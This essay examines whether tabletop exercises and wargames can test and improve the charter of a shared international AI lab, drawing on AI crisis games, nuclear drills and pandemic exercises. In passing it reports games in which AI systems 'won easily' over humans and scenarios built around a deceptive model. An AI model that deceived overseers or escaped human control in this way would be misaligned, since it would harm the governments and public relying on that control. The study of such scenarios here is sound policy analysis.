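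Governments will want more secrecy than that, because the host could learn from an exercise which allies give in first, and a foreign spy could learn how long the lab takes to react. Using letters instead of country names helps a little, though everyone will guess who the host is. Organisers could publish the disputed clauses and the times without attributing any vote or remark. The Express Tribune's *Facebook meeting shows challenges ahead for proposed 'oversight board'* describes a similar compromise at the Singapore workshop, where a reporter could watch but had to withhold participants' names and some details of the discussion.

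The organisers also need to label every message as part of an exercise. Otherwise, a leaked memo about a deceptive model could frighten the public or move stock prices before anyone explained that the model was fictional.

### When players learn to pass

If the same officials take part in the exercise every year, they will learn that somebody always leaks information around hour 20. They will have their deputies waiting by the phone and a press statement ready. They will respond faster, but the lab may be no better prepared for a real emergency that comes without warning.

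Organisers can vary the eight scenarios from the reading test by changing which member is absent, who leaks information and whether the danger is real. They should keep at least two scenarios from the drafters, who might otherwise fit the charter too closely to the tests. AI can help produce the variations. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) found it useful for writing alternative injects (events introduced during an exercise) and keeping a character's emails consistent, but not for decisions that depend on understanding the players and what they need to learn. Unannounced drills are the best check on response times because nobody can prepare specially for them.

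Practice also makes it hard to tell whether a new clause works. In the illustration, the time to quorum fell by nine hours although nobody had changed the meeting clause, so the players had probably become quicker. A fairer test would run the same scenario with two new groups, one using the old lifting clause and the other using the revised one. Two groups of 22 officials would be hard to find, and the sample would still be too small to prove much. AI agents could repeat the comparison hundreds of times, and a small human trial could check whether people misread the clause in the same way as the agents.

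The players also need to know that a bad result won't hurt them. If a government's score affects its budget or its delegate's career, the delegate will avoid risks and hide confusion. The evaluators should grade the charter rather than the players, and count finding a misunderstood clause as a success.

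## Does rehearsal predict or improve what happens later?

People who recommend rehearsing a charter may expect players to find its flaws, governments to fix them, or the players' choices to predict what officials would do in a real emergency. Each expectation needs its own evidence, because students could expose an ambiguous clause without behaving like ministers, and even a very realistic game won't improve a charter if nobody acts on the report. There is good evidence that rehearsals find flaws, mixed evidence that anyone fixes them, and little evidence that players behave as they would in a real crisis.

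### Flaws that players found in AI crisis games

In Intelligence Rising, players run governments such as the US and China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. The game began in a loose form in 2018 and became a more structured tabletop exercise in 2019. In 2024 its three lead facilitators, questioned by an independent party, described what they had learned from 43 games over nearly four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but then had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

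These are the facilitators' impressions, and people remember dramatic games better than dull ones. The results also depend on the rules. For example, players will steal a rival's model if the game makes it easy.

RAND has since run a larger series. Its players act as the US president's senior security advisers, who learn of an AI crisis and have two hours to recommend a response. Girven, one of the researchers, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play in the first year or so. RAND has now run hundreds of AGI simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

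The 1,400 hours are less evidence than they might seem. Each run had thirteen players on average, but people in the same room influence one another, so a run is closer to one observation than to thirteen. Each scenario had fewer than six runs on average. Even if only 60% of such groups would normally make a particular recommendation, six groups would all make it about 5% of the time.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. Players first heard that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it called AGI, and asked for government support. The players had to judge both technical claims, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

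Their advice depended heavily on what they feared. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. An organiser could therefore change the result by inviting different people, which is a serious problem for using the game as a forecast.

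Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also favoured responses so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. A shared lab's charter consists largely of procedures, so rehearsals should let the players representing the host ignore it. Otherwise, the organisers will learn only how the charter works when everyone obeys it.

RAND's other scenarios have the same American viewpoint. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, who responded to a virus designed with AI. The capabilities proposed afterwards included better tracking of how dangerous technology spreads and earlier warning of outbreaks. RAND also ran its "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times. These exercises are useful for finding out what an American delegate would need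 to know, but they can't test a voting rule, because the players all advise one president and no ally has a vote.

The tabletop exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France came closer to a problem that a shared lab would have. In these exercises, criminals were using a model made by a company that the players' government had backed. Shamir and colleagues observed that acting against the company therefore meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. Every member of a shared lab would have this conflict of interest, because each would own part of the lab it might have to stop.

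Those players also lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They relied on the developer's own account of the risks, and international negotiations were too slow to help. They wanted multilateral arrangements that could start quickly. This supports writing emergency clauses in advance, although the players asked for a way to coordinate governments, not for a jointly owned lab.

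CIGI, which proposed the joint safety lab with four risk tiers, also held a full-day scenario exercise in spring 2025 with Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary but recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has run games about an international agreement. In one, a cautious and competent US government led a pause, and the humans easily kept control. In another, China was the cautious country, the US and the AI companies behaved roughly as the organisers expect them to in reality, and the AI systems won easily. China had much less computing power to bargain with and couldn't even persuade Brazil to support its proposal.

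The games give supporters of a US-led lab little evidence that American participation is essential, because the organisers had decided beforehand how cautious each government would be and that China would have few computers. The results mostly followed from those assumptions. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build a coalition. It illustrates well why a weaker country should prepare early, though it is poor evidence of what the US would do.

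The AI Futures Project drew partly on tabletop exercises to develop the plan in *AI 2040*. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This is quite different from a single shared lab with secret weights. Two groups could agree on the danger, run similar exercises and still prefer opposite institutions.

These games have revealed many flaws in how governments would handle an AI crisis, but none seems to have had players make decisions under a lab's charter, so the quorum, veto and emergency clauses of a shared lab remain untested.

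### What governments learn by working together

Governments have more experience with joint drills in nuclear safety. The IAEA's largest emergency exercise, ConvEx-3, takes place every three to five years and tests arrangements under two treaties, one on notifying other countries of an accident and the other on sending help. The NEA, the OECD's nuclear agency, reports that the 2025 exercise simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă power plant and involved 85 national and international organisations over 36 hours.

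Romania also hosted the exercise in 2005. That July, national authorities discussed a draft report from the IACRNA, a committee of international organisations that coordinates the response to nuclear accidents. After the 2025 exercise, the IAEA (2025) promised a final report in time to guide a conference in Riyadh that December. Both times, the organisers planned a meeting where people who could change the arrangements would hear what had gone wrong. Before its own exercise begins, a lab could likewise schedule the council session that will consider fixes.

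The Fukushima accident in March 2011 tested this system in a real emergency. The IAEA and its members had held ConvEx-3 exercises in 2005 and 2008, but they still had trouble explaining the danger clearly to the world. Japan ordered people within 20 kilometres of the plant to evacuate, while the US advised its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away. The IAEA passed on Japan's information but had no clear mandate to forecast how the accident might develop.

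Members gave the IAEA that task in an action plan later in 2011, after the accident had exposed the gap. By 2025 the IAEA listed "assessment and prognosis" among the things the drill had emphasised. The NEA also practised collecting the protective measures that other countries were taking. The members therefore repaired the system and then rehearsed the repair, but it took a disaster to prompt them. Nobody can know how much worse the response would have been without the earlier drills.

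ConvEx-3 is also easier than what a shared lab would need to practise. In the exercise, each government mainly has to share information and protect its own people, and two governments can give different advice. Nine members sharing one model would need a single decision on whether to continue or stop a training run.

National AI safety institutes have done some technical work together. Britain, the US and Singapore led a first joint test of a model in late 2024. A second round checked how well models followed safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third examined AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants in the third round,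 including Japan, Kenya and the European Commission. The US is not listed as a participant in either later round, so we can learn little from them about how the US would work with partners in a lab it hosted.

In the third round, testers saw that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, and that automated and human graders might disagree about the same result (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026). The institute then worked with its Korean counterpart on a smaller test with more realistic tasks and tools. According to the institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, both sides learned about the agents and about running tests with several parties.

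Disagreement between graders would matter a great deal in a shared lab. Suppose a charter requires a pause if a model passes fewer than 95 of 100 tasks in an agreed safety test. An automated grader passes the model on 97 tasks, but human reviewers pass it on 91. The host will cite the first figure and worried allies will cite the second. The institutes could publish both results, but a council has to act on one of them, so the charter should specify who grades the test and what happens when graders disagree.

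The institutes also improved their methods quickly, because the people who found the problems could fix them without a new law, and nobody lost money or power when they rewrote a task. Pandemic planners have had a much harder time fixing the problems they find.

### What Britain and the US repaired before COVID-19

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) describes a three-day exercise in October 2016 in which national departments, local responders and health services across Britain responded to a simulated severe flu pandemic. The evaluators concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient, and identified 22 detailed lessons.

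The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) led a similar exercise in 2019, called Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, tourists spread a new flu from China, and by the time officials declared a pandemic on day 47, they expected 110 million Americans to become ill. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) begins its key findings with legal authority, funding and planning, and concludes that the department's legal powers to lead the response were inadequate and sometimes conflicted with one another.

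| | Cygnus | Crimson Contagion |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2016 | January to August 2019 |
| Main problem found | Plans and capacity too weak for a severe pandemic | Unclear authority, too little funding, weak planning |
| Time left before COVID-19 reached the country | Just over three years | About five months |
| Repairs by then | 14 of 22 lessons complete in Scotland | Little action on many lessons |

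The last row needs some interpretation because a completion rate doesn't show how important the unfinished work is. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that eight of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus were incomplete in Scotland when COVID-19 arrived, a completion rate of 64%. The missing eight included testing whether protective masks fitted staff and expanding social care, both of which turned out to matter enormously. A lab that counted finished repairs could likewise overrate its progress if it corrected ten typing errors in its charter but left the emergency clause for later.

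The main obstacle in Britain was competition for officials' time. According to NHS Providers, which represents health service organisations, senior health official Emma Reed told the UK's public inquiry that important parts of the pandemic flu programme set up after Cygnus had not received priority. The government had reassigned many planners to prepare for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union.

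Crimson Contagion is weaker evidence of neglect. HuffPost relayed a New York Times report that the Trump administration had done little about many of its lessons. But HHS finished its report in January 2020, the same month the US confirmed its first Covid-19 case. Even a determined government would have struggled to get new powers and money from Congress so quickly. If leading AI developers make a dangerous advance five months after a lab's first rehearsal, the lab's members will also have little time to act on what they learned.

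The US also had an older problem with learning from exercises. GAO's *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021), an audit for Congress, found that four key departments had written many joint plans for biological emergencies and run many exercises together, but had no routine way to examine the results jointly and find the causes of recurring problems. Each department could complete its own list of fixes while a disagreement between two of them remained.

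One change made after Cygnus worked well. British officials drafted emergency legislation for a flu pandemic and kept it ready. When COVID-19 came, the government adapted the draft into the Coronavirus Act, which became law in March 2020. This is unusually direct support for writing a charter in advance, because officials in a hurry were able to reuse a text written for a different disease. However, the government had a large majority and only one parliament to persuade.

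A rehearsal can also prepare people for the wrong emergency. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The health department had expected any new infectious disease other than flu to stay mostly inside hospitals and kill few people. Emma Reed, an official in the department, knew of no discussions about planning for self-isolation, closed borders or mass quarantine.

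Yet officials had rehearsed an outbreak of a coronavirus, MERS, in a smaller exercise called Alice in February 2016. Its participants recommended comparing quarantine with self-isolation, but the people planning for flu apparently didn't act on this useful finding. A lab that tests its charter against two scenarios, the theft of a model and a model that deceives, should give both sets of findings to the same drafters.

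The Inquiry recommended holding a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and publishing the lessons promptly. In its June 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) marked a related recommendation for regular public reports on preparedness as closed, but it was still working on those about exercises and their lessons. Publication should help because outsiders can then ask why a fix is overdue. The government had withheld the Cygnus report from the public until October 2020, too late for its lessons to help anyone prepare for the first wave.

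A charter should be easier to fix than a health service, because drafters can correct an ambiguous fraction in an afternoon, while training care workers takes years. But drafters may need the consent of the country that benefits from the ambiguity. In the fictional 72-hour exercise, the host used an unclear clause to resume AI training, so it would have a reason to resist the correction. Members should therefore rehearse the charter before they sign it, while the host still wants something from them.

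### Whether players behave as they would in a real crisis

Most research on emergency exercises can't show whether they predict or improve later performance. In a 2017 review of health emergency exercises, Elena Skryabina and colleagues found that researchers mostly asked participants what they had learned, or tested their knowledge soon afterwards. Few studies compared how trained and untrained teams performed in a later emergency. Such comparisons are difficult because disasters are rare, and the organisations that hold the most exercises probably also have more money and better staff.

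People can offer more when they don't have to pay. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) examined 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay for something with what they, or others, paid in real money. The hypothetical amount was typically about a third higher. A delegate who offers money or computers in a game may be similarly generous, because their government doesn't have to provide them. Exercises are therefore likely to overstate how easily members will agree on anything expensive.

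The players may also have changed jobs. Jeremy Hunt, Britain's health secretary during Cygnus, later told the Inquiry that officials in the exercise had asked him to approve moving patients out of intensive care to free up capacity, and that he refused. Organisers most want to observe this kind of choice, made by the person who would have made it in a real crisis. But Hunt left the post in 2018, so other ministers decided during the pandemic. A lab should record which results depended on a particular minister and repeat those parts of the exercise when that minister leaves.

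Supporters of wargames can point to some impressive predictions. In September 1964, senior American officials took part in Sigma II, a Pentagon game about Vietnam. In the game, bombing failed to make North Vietnam give in, and the American side was drawn towards a ground war. Their government still began sustained bombing and landed combat troops in March 1965, and much of what followed had already happened in the game.

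One famous success doesn't show how often games predict correctly, because people easily forget the predictions that failed. A proper test would require players to record specific predictions and someone to check all of them.

Events in 2026 allow a rough check on RAND's Two Moonshots. Some of its players had wanted to bypass normal procedures, and the US government's order against Anthropic's new models in June 2026 was indeed abrupt. But the players in Predd and colleagues' exercises had often discussed helping leading companies with capital, looser energy rules and access to government data, whereas the government ordered a leading company to cut off its foreign users. The scenario and the real case were too different for this to count as a failed prediction, but it illustrates that players tend to answer the question the organisers set.

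Besides choosing the question, organisers can change an exercise while it is running. In Millennium Challenge, a huge American military exercise in 2002, retired general Paul Van Riper played the enemy and sank much of the US fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers returned the ships to play and restricted what Van Riper could do. They had a reasonable argument, since thousands of troops still had other things to practise, but the changes also protected the American plan from its worst result. A lab's host would probably pay for most of its exercises, so another member should appoint the chief evaluator.

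Replaying a game many times with AI players would remove some of these problems, but only if the models behave like people. The models that Solopova and colleagues tested often chose differently from students. Comparing models with experts is more useful for a lab, but harder to arrange.

Wolfe's game in November 2025 used a hypothetical Arctic crisis to test whether an AI system could credibly act as a state across several domains. The human players were NATO defence attachés, so they could judge whether its moves resembled Russia's, but only against their own idea of Russia. If they shared a mistaken view of Russia, an AI system whose moves fit that view would look realistic to all of them.

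The same month, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre held Frontlines of Rasputitsa, its first wargame experiment with AI. The organisers used AI in every part of the game at once to see whether people and AI could work together in such games, according to the Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025). Testing everything together is a sensible way to discover practical difficulties, but it is less helpful for deciding which AI roles to trust, because a good result could come from better maps, faster calculations or more realistic opponents.

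In an earlier study with more human players, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts a fictional US-China crisis and had language models play it too. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed in the specific actions they chose. The models' results also changed when researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players before deciding, and these discussions were unrealistically harmonious. The models are now very old, so the size of the differences may be out of date, but the design problem remains. Someone testing a lab's charter could get one result by having a model cast each country's vote directly and another by having it first simulate an argument inside each government.

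Rehearsals probably predict some things much better than others. A night-time drill that uses the real phone numbers measures almost exactly what the lab needs to know. A minister's willingness to defy an ally is far harder to reproduce, because the minister in the game has no voters, no frightened colleagues and no lasting relationship to damage.

EFAI could test the difference with little effort. Its seven founders will soon have to divide its computing time among research programmes. Six months beforehand, their officials could spend a day rehearsing that decision under the draft rules and record how each country voted, how long the decision took and which clause caused the most trouble. An outside evaluator would keep the record sealed until the real decision. Seven votes on one question would prove little, but if the founders repeated the exercise for five years of budgets and appointments,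 they could directly compare how governments rehearsed running an AI lab with how they ran it, which nobody can do now.
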